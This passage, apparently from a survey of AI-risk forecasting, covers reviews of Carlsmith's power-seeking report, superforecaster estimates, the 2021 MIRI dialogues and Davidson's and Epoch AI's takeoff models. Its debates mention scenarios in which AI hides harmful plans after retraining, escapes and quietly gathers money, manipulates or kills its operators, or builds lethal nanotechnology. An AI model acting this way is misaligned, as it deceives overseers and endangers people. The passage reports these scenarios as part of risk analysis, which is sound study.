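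He gave three reasons why warning shots might still not be enough. People could fix the symptom and leave the cause, for example by penalising an AI for lying in a way that teaches it to tell only lies they can't detect. More capable systems would be better at avoiding detection, so incidents might become rarer and the problem might seem solved. And some developers might continue even if everyone understood the danger.

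Carlsmith compared this last possibility to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the issue reached high levels of government in the late 1960s, but the problem was still getting worse in 2021. One anonymous reviewer found the comparison misleading because far more people can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build advanced AI. Carlsmith had noted that damage from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

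A fast takeoff would make warning shots less useful, because people would have little time to respond to the first ones before AI systems could avoid giving any more.

### Twelve reviewers, from almost zero to 77%

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith began publishing the reviews in December 2021, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which eventually included twelve. An academic economist wrote another but declined to make it public.

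Four of the reviewers were philosophers: Thorstad, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. The others included Soares, Kokotajlo, Garfinkel, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. Two more, an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team, remained anonymous.

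| Reviewer | Risk by 2070 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Carlsmith gave too little positive argument that AI would seek power, and permanent disempowerment is very unlikely |
| Anonymous computer scientist | below 0.001% | The definition of APS systems is doubtful, and the argument neglects how human misuse and misaligned AI are connected |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | AI will take longer, and developers may find it easy to select against power-seeking |
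| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Competition among many AI systems makes correction fairly easy |
| Wallace | 2% | AI will take longer, and learning to build APS systems probably involves learning to understand their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Warning shots will probably lead people to prevent high-impact failures |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | If AI took power, it might be AI that people should have empowered anyway |
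| Nanda | 9% | Carlsmith treated decisions about deployment as too rational and neglected human biases |
| Levinstein | 12% | The balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI needs more attention |
| Lifland | 30% | Asking how disaster happens hides how hard lasting safety is to reach |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | AI will arrive sooner, alignment is hard, and society will respond badly |
| Soares | at least 77% | Society is too incompetent to solve even a moderately hard alignment problem in time |

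The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest. The median is about 3%, slightly below Carlsmith's 5%, but the three highest estimates raise the mean to about 17%. Neither is a good measure of expert opinion, since Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and few of them were mainstream machine-learning researchers.

Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he assigned probabilities of 0.1% to the premise about alignment difficulty and 0.5% to the one about disempowerment. He later pursued his doubts about the mathematical case for power-seeking in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

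### Whether competition would keep AI in check

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that society already controls many powerful agents whose aims conflict with everyone else's. Laws and competitors, for example, limit what Amazon can do. He expected a misaligned AI to appear in a world full of other advanced systems, some of which would defend computers against hacking or help researchers solve alignment. If one AI became dangerous, governments could stop chip shipments or destroy its data centres. He thought a catastrophe would require either a sudden takeoff or many systems that all deceived people for years.

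Carlsmith replied that AI systems could keep one another in check without keeping people in power. No single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have very little control over their future. He imagined several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be too evenly matched for one to win, while people could no longer compete with any of them.

He also questioned whether the failures would have to be a coincidence, since if nobody knew how to align APS systems, everyone building them would be building misaligned ones. The systems would not need to coordinate their deception from the start. One that escaped and quietly made money might never be corrected, and the world might treat it as just one more problem.

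Aschenbrenner's argument is persuasive for a single rogue system, but it depends on people having defenders they can trust. Carlsmith accepted that weaker AI might help researchers align stronger AI, and thought this was one of the main ways things could go well. He doubted that people could rely on misaligned systems to fight one another for long, because a system needs more freedom and resources to win a fight.

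Aschenbrenner also gave catastrophe only 50%. He expected the values of uncorrected systems to be only slightly wrong, and perhaps better than human values.

Garfinkel, answering the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found it hard to picture what permanent disempowerment would look like. He asked about a world Robin Hanson described, in which software copies of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith replied that he would tend to count the copies as human. But he acknowledged that AI might gain power through a long series of voluntary trades, even though most people would not have wanted the outcome if they had thought about it. It is unclear whether this would count as disempowerment under his definition.

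Garfinkel also thought Carlsmith should distinguish more sharply between a single AI model and a large organisation of many models. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station, and a future equivalent might divide the work among separate AI systems. If the danger came from how the parts interacted, studying the inside of one neural network might help less, and keeping people involved at key points might help more. Carlsmith agreed that this would be more hopeful, but said that if developers still had to train the parts because they could not write them by hand, much of the important thinking might take place inside parts they didn't understand.

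The section explaining why people might knowingly use misaligned systems changed Garfinkel's mind the most. His risk estimate remained low, partly because he put the probability that alignment would be difficult at only 15%.

### Why Soares expected failure

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used a shorter version of the argument that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. It has three premises:

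| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | 5% | 77% |

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems. Soares expected that an AI that understood proteins well enough could design tiny machines that killed everyone at once. He thought it could earn money anonymously and hire people online to make the first components. Carlsmith found it much harder to explain how AI would take over without such technology, biological weapons or an unlimited ability to hack computers. He conceded that methods nobody had thought of might be the greatest danger.

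Soares thought people would fail at alignment if it took longer than the period between the first sufficiently capable AI and someone's decision to deploy one, even if the problem was not uniquely difficult. He imagined developers who see an AI planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer appear, which might only teach it to hide them. He cited the response to Covid-19 as evidence of how badly institutions behave under pressure.

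Carlsmith thought the heads of leading AI companies would react much more strongly to an explicit plan for mass murder. He expected researchers to have years to learn from weaker systems, and noted that even irrational fear of new technology could make people more careful. He was less confident about subtler forms of misbehaviour. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how people and institutions would behave, so it is hard to settle with technical evidence alone.

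### The superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment ran a larger test with 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The FTX Future Fund initiated the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000.

Good Judgment classed ten of the forecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. In September 2022 they read the report and individually answered a survey. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgements. Everyone could update their answers in May 2023. The table compares the medians with Carlsmith's original figures.

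| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Separate answers, 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and much more optimistic about the second. Their final medians imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes over $1 trillion of damage by 2070, not far below the 14% implied by his numbers. With his figures for disempowerment and catastrophe, their overall estimate would have been 4%. They therefore disagreed with him mainly about whether humanity could recover from a very large failure, and how bad it would be if it could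 not.

They also gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI existed by 2070, they thought there was a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 40% for AGI looks low compared with their 80% for APS systems by the same year. AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but Carlsmith was unsure whether that explained such a large gap.

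In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith wrote that the results had changed his view somewhat, but not much. He did not find the forecasters' arguments very persuasive, and he had already known that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He also noted that superforecasters had proved themselves mostly on shorter-term questions. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because he saw this as largely an ethical question.

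These are reasonable grounds for caution, but the result still matters. Carlsmith acknowledged that the forecasters could be right even if their written arguments seem weak, because they may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining them. He also accepted that a low estimate from them should make him less worried if a high one would have made him more worried.

### The multiple stage fallacy

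Several critics thought Carlsmith's method was likely to produce a low number whatever the facts. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 analysis of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver divided the contest into six stages, and a 50% chance of surviving each one gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning.

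Splitting a claim into stages can mislead in several ways. When people judge a premise, they may forget to assume that the earlier ones have come true. For example, if AI has caused $1 trillion of damage, precautions have failed repeatedly, which should raise the chance of further failure. People may also avoid probabilities close to 100% because they sound overconfident. If six premises each deserve 95%, the conclusion has a 74% chance of being true, but a cautious person who gives each 80% gets 26%. The conclusion may also come true even if some of the premises don't.

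Soares thought even his own 77% was probably too low for this reason. He also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a series of things going wrong, when survival might depend on a series of things going right.

Lifland made a similar point with an analogy from board games. Good players look for positions that are likely to lead to a win, instead of only asking how they might lose. For AI, such a position might be one where the leading developers had agreed to slow down, safe systems were monitoring for dangerous ones, and researchers had time to finish their work. He thought Carlsmith's framing led readers to imagine one dangerous system and ask whether it would succeed. Safety requires that no developer ever deploys a system that succeeds. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%.

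Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other subjects, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that other risks were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that he could have emphasized the need for such a situation more.

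Carlsmith had anticipated much of the criticism. Besides the three-premise version, he wrote out the argument in positive terms, giving the probability that each step would not happen, and again found about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. These checks are weak because he deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions and, as he admitted, was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The positive version also restates the same steps, so it doesn't address Lifland's question about what lasting safety would require.

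Some of the reviewers' numbers fit the critics' suspicion. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with their overall median of 1%, but this gap is poor evidence of a fallacy because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' overall estimates. In the 2022 answers, the medians multiply to 0.9%, which is higher than the overall median of 0.3%.

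Carlsmith's main defence was that some events do require many conditions, and that combining them into one or two premises can hide this. A list of everything needed for safety could just as easily bias people in the opposite direction. If safety required six achievements and a cautious person gave each an 80% chance, disaster would look 74% likely.

The number of stages also explains little of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, who remained at 5% and 77% when they used the same three premises. Carlsmith thought they differed because he was somewhat more hopeful on many separate questions, including the difficulty of alignment, the speed of takeoff and the competence of institutions. If he was wrong about most of them for the same reason, his estimate was far too low. Showing that requires evidence about AI and the people who build it, not just an objection to multiplying six probabilities.

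## The late-2021 dialogues between MIRI and researchers close to Open Philanthropy

In September 2021, a few months after Carlsmith finished his draft, Soares began moderating a series of written conversations about many of the questions on which he and Carlsmith disagreed. In most of them, Yudkowsky argued with researchers who expected AI to progress more gradually or to be easier to control. Yudkowsky and Soares both worked at MIRI, a non-profit that studies how to make very powerful AI safe, and thought humanity was likely to fail at this.

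The other participants' ties to Open Philanthropy varied. Karnofsky and Cotra worked there. Christiano had advised it but by then ran his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center. MIRI (2021) listed Richard Ngo at OpenAI, Rohin Shah at DeepMind and Carl Shulman at the Future of Humanity Institute. None of these three was on Open Philanthropy's staff, though it had given grants to OpenAI, to Shulman's institute and to the Berkeley research centre where Shah used to work. Open Philanthropy had also funded MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work himself, commented on several of the discussions.

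The participants typed to one another in private chat channels, often for 90 minutes at a time, while others watched and added remarks. Between sessions they summarized one another's arguments and corrected the summaries. Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited the transcripts, removing almost nothing except some names. The complete list in Bensinger (2021), *2021 MIRI Conversations*, also includes Yudkowsky's essay on biological comparisons and Karnofsky's reply. Publication began in November 2021, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last transcripts and a public question session.

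Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument. He chose each reply to address what the other person doubted, so a long exchange might show only that people kept disputing a point he considered obvious.

### Whether a useful AI would have to be a dangerous planner

Ngo and Yudkowsky opened the series by discussing what would happen once someone built AGI. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few developers would have it for the first three months to two years. After that, it would spread so widely that someone would build a version that destroyed the world. He thought an early developer would therefore have to use its own AI to stop the others, which he called a pivotal act. His example was using AI to build microscopic machines that melt every graphics chip on Earth. He was not proposing this, but he thought any act that worked would have to be about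 as drastic.

Ngo suggested that the AI could instead make a breakthrough in alignment research. He expected AI to become much better than people at understanding the world before it became much better at seeking power. Human brains evolved to survive in harsh conditions and compete with other people, and hardly at all to do science, which is nearly the opposite of how researchers train a network on mathematics or science. GPT-3 could already reason about many subjects while showing little sign of pursuing goals. A later system might run experiments very well for a few days but lose track of what it was doing over a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long.

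Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much abilities overlap. A system that learns to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, even if nobody wanted it to. Natural selection favoured people who could chip stone handaxes and outwit their rivals, and people with the same kind of brain later built nuclear power plants. He thought GPT-3 was different because it relied on a vast number of shallow memorised patterns.

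They disagreed less about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might well become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming a dangerous planner, since a computer can check the proof and the AI doesn't need to know about the physical world. He would have switched to that approach at once if one formal proof could save the world, but he knew of no pivotal act that required only theorems. Science worried him more because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the world and plan experiments to test them.

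Ngo then proposed an AI that writes plans for people to carry out but takes no action itself. He suggested that training might make it spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who read the plan. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be somewhat safer, but said that if it was designing nanotechnology, spending even 1% of its effort on how to kill its operators would be lethal. He argued that the danger comes from the plan itself, no matter who carries it out.

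Soares explained this by comparing a good plan to a laser. A plan that will succeed in almost any circumstances has to include ways around obstacles, much as a laser aimed at a distant target may need refocusing in fog. People who try to shut the AI down are another obstacle. The designers therefore need a plan that gets around every obstacle except their own interference. Yudkowsky said that people at MIRI workshops had spent days looking for a way to do this and had not found one.

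The argument is most convincing for long plans that must succeed against opposition, and less so for research in which people check each step. Ngo was mainly interested in systems only a little above human level. He pointed out that people vary greatly in how consistently they pursue goals, partly because of the culture they grow up in, so the first superhuman systems might vary too. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he noted that AI had already met several famous challenges, including chess, with much less general ability than people had expected them to require.

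Ngo also thought Yudkowsky trusted broad abstractions too much. He saw the same mistake in Yudkowsky's earlier writing about AI that improves itself, and they debated this criticism in another dialogue. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that AI had become far more capable without improving itself, and that he may have missed this possibility because he was busy arguing with Robin Hanson, who expected slower and more specialised progress. But he did not accept that the same criticism applied to his views on planning.

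Soares thought the discussion was close to the heart of the disagreement when it turned to whether AI based on shallow patterns could do enough to protect the world. He expected an abrupt change once systems could make deeper plans, and he spent almost none of his effort on the safety of existing systems. He suspected that Ngo considered this change unlikely.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about politics. Ngo suggested that AI might help the United States and China monitor each other's projects, or produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders slow down. Yudkowsky thought effective monitoring was politically unrealistic, and that persuading leaders would require superhuman manipulation, one of the worst abilities to give an AI. Ngo preferred to discuss how minds work, where he thought they both had more to contribute. This left a large gap in the discussion, because how powerful the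 AI has to be depends on what governments are willing to do without it.

### Whether progress would be smooth

On 14 September, Yudkowsky wrote a long, hostile commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay about gradual takeoff, then discussed it with him. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) describe very different futures. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

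He supported this with examples of technologies that achieved little until they crossed a threshold. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows exponentially if the ratio is 1.001. The Wright brothers did not first build an aeroplane that flew at a fifth of the speed. No cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example was that chimpanzees have nearly all the biological equipment of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He also cited two AI systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, the second of which is a DeepMind system that predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected.

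Christiano thought most of these were poor guides to a technology that many well-funded teams were trying to improve. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers want each new system to be as useful as possible. Before AlphaGo, individual programmers had written the best Go programs, so a large laboratory could get a few years ahead of them by spending more. He expected total investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before AI became dangerous, and by then competitors would have found most of the easy improvements. He also thought that if someone could build an AI that transformed itself in a day, someone would have built one years earlier that could do it in a month.

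When Cotra joined the discussion on 20 September (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), Christiano returned to the subject of board games. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of the strength of chess programs over time and say whether the switch to neural networks produced a noticeable jump.

They also disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it an impressive demonstration that was still almost useless, and expected its value to reach under $10 million a year and then double annually. He thought AI would eventually double the speed of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, but he thought people would see the acceleration coming.

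Lists of examples can't settle the argument, because almost any invention looks sudden by one measure and gradual by another. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it was critical. Christiano had the advantage of a theory that some technologies advance suddenly because few people had been working on them. But the theory helps only if many teams are already funding the method that leads to AGI. In a later session with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Bensinger asked them to suppose that an undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as people without much computing power. He did not see how the modest effect of most past innovations could rule out its existence.

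### What each expected to see before the end

Christiano expected many visible signs before AI became uncontrollable. A company such as Google might spend hundreds of billions of dollars to automate AI research, chip factories would expand enormously, and AI revenue would probably reach trillions. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

Yudkowsky expected much less to show up in economic statistics, because he thought regulation was holding the economy back more than a lack of technology was. Companies could already design a vaccine in a day, but they needed years to get permission to sell it. Better machines would not lead to more houses where the law forbade building them. He thought AI might end the world before self-driving cars went on general sale, even if that AI was capable of driving them. Christiano thought it unlikely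 that every country would block new factories, robots and solar panels.

This disagreement about regulation was why they had so little to bet on. Christiano had assumed that if AI could end the world without warning, companies should also sometimes produce $100 billion products without warning. Yudkowsky did not expect that, so steadily rising revenue would not count against his view. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a big part of the economy in ten years but nobody had built AGI. He could imagine self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and a $100 billion industry selling AI companions by then.

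Christiano concluded that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether an AI would improve explosively past some threshold of general ability. He thought that idea was "bonkers", but it implied few differences in what they should see before then. He was willing to leave it there if Yudkowsky did not later claim that events had proved him right. Yudkowsky said that his more confident predictions were about AI well beyond the human level, and compared the period before that to atmospheric turbulence. This doesn't make his view false, but it makes it very hard to test while there is still time to act on the result.

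Several proposed bets failed for practical reasons. One was on whether income from Codex would rise smoothly or in jumps, but a company's income can differ greatly from its product's value, and the timing of jumps depends on when the company releases new versions. A bet on 10% world growth had a worse problem, since Yudkowsky could win only when the world was about to end.

Christiano did predict that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies that benefited from AI, because he thought Nvidia was selling its chips at a tenfold markup that competitors would erode. He was willing to use TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, as the comparison. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's. But Yudkowsky had declined to predict the opposite, so the failed prediction is better evidence about Christiano's knowledge of the chip industry than about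 takeoff.

### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

They eventually found one near-term event on which their probabilities differed, which was AI meeting a gold-medal challenge for the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, by 2025. In November 2021, a reader commented on one of the dialogues that the forecasting site Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

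Christiano, who had taken part in the 2008 Olympiad, at first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach for an AI. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he put the chance at 8%. He gave 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the contests. He thought silver or bronze was more likely, at perhaps 20%. His *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) set out the terms. The AI had to exist before the contest, keep to the contestants' time limits, and reach the gold standard in any year from 2022 to 2025.

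Both men therefore thought a gold medal was unlikely. No money was at stake, and they scored the forecast in "bits" of credibility. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would gain Yudkowsky one bit, enough to double his weight relative to Christiano's for someone who had trusted them equally. Christiano had given 92% to there being no gold medal and Yudkowsky 84%, so that result would gain Christiano only about an eighth of a bit. When a reader objected that doubling was far too much for a question neither had studied closely, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little.

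In July 2024, two DeepMind systems solved four of the six International Math Olympiad problems and finished one point short of gold, though they took longer than the contest allows. Shortly before the 2025 contest, the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%. Christiano posted detailed rules on the market page for judging the result. He would accept an AI company's own grading if it was defensible, but would give no partial credit, and the company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems. He added that AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

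On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limits and without tools. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had done the same, and the contest's graders confirmed its score. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

The Manifold market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", according to a later comment on Christiano's post. The event Christiano had thought less likely did not occur, because neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which counted under the terms as the hardest that year. It was in combinatorics, an area where he had doubted that language models could solve hard problems. Yudkowsky later treated the medal as evidence against other forecasters too. In a discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past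 AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a reply that is evidently his complained that a funder could hire supposed superforecasters and be told that gold by 2025 had a 1% chance.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said he would raise them somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

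The second change is easy to overinterpret. Christiano had warned that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few companies had invested in automated theorem proving, so even a sudden success would not show that progress is sudden in crowded fields. The work had little economic value and hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate. Moving from four problems to five in a year also looks fairly gradual. Success at mathematics is weak evidence of dangerous planning too, since Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AI might become superhuman at theorem proving without such planning.

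Yudkowsky's estimate was also less unusual than the bet suggested. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, and Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet. After the result, another commenter said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### What the dialogues achieved

After two sessions with Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares thought the discussions were going slightly better than he had expected. Tallinn had learned a few new things, and Ngo said he had a much clearer outline of Yudkowsky's views on planning. Yudkowsky did not know whether publishing the conversations would help, but preferred it to "saying nothing". Ngo and Yudkowsky both finished those sessions holding their original positions.

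The transcripts were so long that many readers needed a guide. Shah summarized the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and his summary became the starting point for the last dialogue in the series, between himself and Yudkowsky. He published a revised version of the summary in his newsletter. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander (2022) traced the argument about takeoff back to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an entry in a Berkeley competition for explaining difficult work, renamed the two sides gradualists and catastrophists.

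Yudkowsky was pessimistic about their influence. In the 2025 discussion, he said that his essay on biological forecasts was clearly correct in retrospect but had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy, as he had expected. A researcher who had once worked at the Berkeley centre replied that the essay was still unconvincing. The researcher still thought AI was unlikely, at least by that forum's standards, to ruin humanity, because little evidence on the question had appeared since.

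## Compute as the measure of AI progress: later models, institutions and laws

Christiano and Yudkowsky had no agreed unit for measuring AI progress when they argued about whether it was smooth. Forecasters who built on Cotra's report used effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when algorithms need only a tenth of the compute they needed in 2020, the run counts as 10<sup>26</sup> effective FLOP with 2020 as the base year.

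Researchers can estimate both parts. They estimate a run's FLOP from how many chips the developer used, how fast the chips were and how long they ran. They estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same test score. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model that Epoch AI built, cites estimates that the compute needed halves every 9 to 16 months. It also cites scaling laws, which are equations that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of training data.

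The paper also cites Moravec's 1976 estimate that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the brain that handles vision. At the pace of Moore's law, closing that gap would take until about 2016, and machines did become good at recognising images around then. But one success is weak evidence, and Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010 failed.

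If capability depends only on effective compute, AI can improve suddenly only if effective compute jumps or a small increase has a very large effect. Chips, budgets and algorithms usually change gradually, so progress looks continuous. But part of this smoothness comes from the measure itself, which treats every new idea as a reduction in the compute needed. Yudkowsky had already criticised Cotra's report for this assumption. Continuous progress can also be very fast, as Davidson found when he studied takeoff.

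### Davidson's takeoff model

In a 2023 Open Philanthropy report, Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counts if companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year, even if they haven't yet, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output pays for labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

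Cotra had let algorithms, chip prices and spending follow fixed trends. Davidson made them respond to AI itself, using the equation:

effective compute of the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. As AI takes over more tasks in software and hardware research, people concentrate on the remaining tasks and research speeds up. Better algorithms, better chips and the extra spending that a larger economy can afford then raise effective compute. The next training run produces AI that can do still more tasks, and the loop repeats.

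If AI does half the tasks, for example, people can put twice as much work into each of the others, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of its half than people did. Davidson's best guess was that this could raise the total gain to at most eightfold, because the tasks that still need people limit total output. By the same estimate, automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. He applied the same reasoning to research.

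Davidson estimated from past data how much progress research spending produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had coincided with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, the figure was about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate about 6% of tasks, and that investment would then rise faster. He did not model why investors would do this, and called his assumptions about it "hacky".

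### From 20% to 100% of tasks

The length of takeoff depends heavily on the "effective FLOP gap", which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks. Davidson's central estimates, assuming 2020 algorithms, were 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP for AGI and 10<sup>32</sup> for the 20% mark, a gap of 10,000 times. He considered gaps from about 10 to 100 million times plausible.

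Davidson's estimates of the gap differed depending on the evidence he used. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as it used for GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about 100,000 times as much compute. Comparing human brains gave a smaller estimate. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points. He thought that would be enough to cross the gap, and that it was equivalent to using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. He admitted that this was a heroic extrapolation. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI can be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

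Two further arguments conflict in the same way. If the easier tasks need only seconds of experience per data point and the hardest need months, the compute gap between them is more than 100,000-fold. But companies have to reorganise work around a machine that automates only part of a job, so AI that can do a fifth of the work without much reorganisation may already be close to doing all of it.

If AI did none of the research, a simple calculation gave a takeoff of about eight years, and a more careful one about 12. Including automation shortened this to five. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, which gave a median of about three years:

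| Percentile of simulations | 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy | 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | Year AI can automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 2029 |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 2043 |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 9.6 years | 2070 |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 2100 or later |

The takeoff lengths cover only simulations in which AI reaches the 100% mark by 2100. Takeoff is shorter for the whole economy because AI may already have automated much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of tasks elsewhere.

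Davidson's median date of 2043 was ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same range of training requirements. That range was still the most important input. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, the median date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. The model added a way to calculate takeoff, but its results still depended on uncertain biological comparisons.

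Davidson also showed that a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner. If AGI's difficulty stays the same, a wider gap between AGI and weaker but useful AI means that the weaker AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. He found that shortening takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three.

After allowing for what the model left out, Davidson kept his median estimate of three years for takeoff. He gave a 10% chance that it would take about four months or less and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years. He also expected superintelligence within a year of AGI unless people deliberately slowed down, because copies of the AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold.

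These results suggested that even if Christiano was right that AI would improve continuously, governments might have only a few years between the first very large economic effects and full automation. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying. Alexander, who wrote the essay, regretted having called such a takeoff "slow".

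### Epoch AI and the GATE model

Epoch AI coded Davidson's model and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Jaime Sevilla and several other researchers founded the organisation in 2022, after compiling data on the compute used to train past AI systems. Open Philanthropy gave it about $2 million that year and about $7 million in 2023. Epoch AI now tracks training compute, chip prices, algorithmic efficiency, the supply of data and test scores, so forecasters can check many of the inputs that Cotra had to estimate from a few studies.

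In March 2025, Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). GATE takes the idea of a FLOP gap from Davidson and its default training requirement, about 3×10<sup>36</sup> effective FLOP, from Cotra. It uses Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power to work out how much compute AI would need to perform the hardest tasks. Agreement between GATE and the earlier reports is therefore not independent confirmation.

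The main change is that GATE calculates investment, whereas Davidson assumed how fast spending would grow. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research to make people as well off as possible over time. Expanding the supply of chips quickly is expensive, partly because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster. It also assumes that AI can replace people without extra equipment such as robots, which makes its forecasts too fast.

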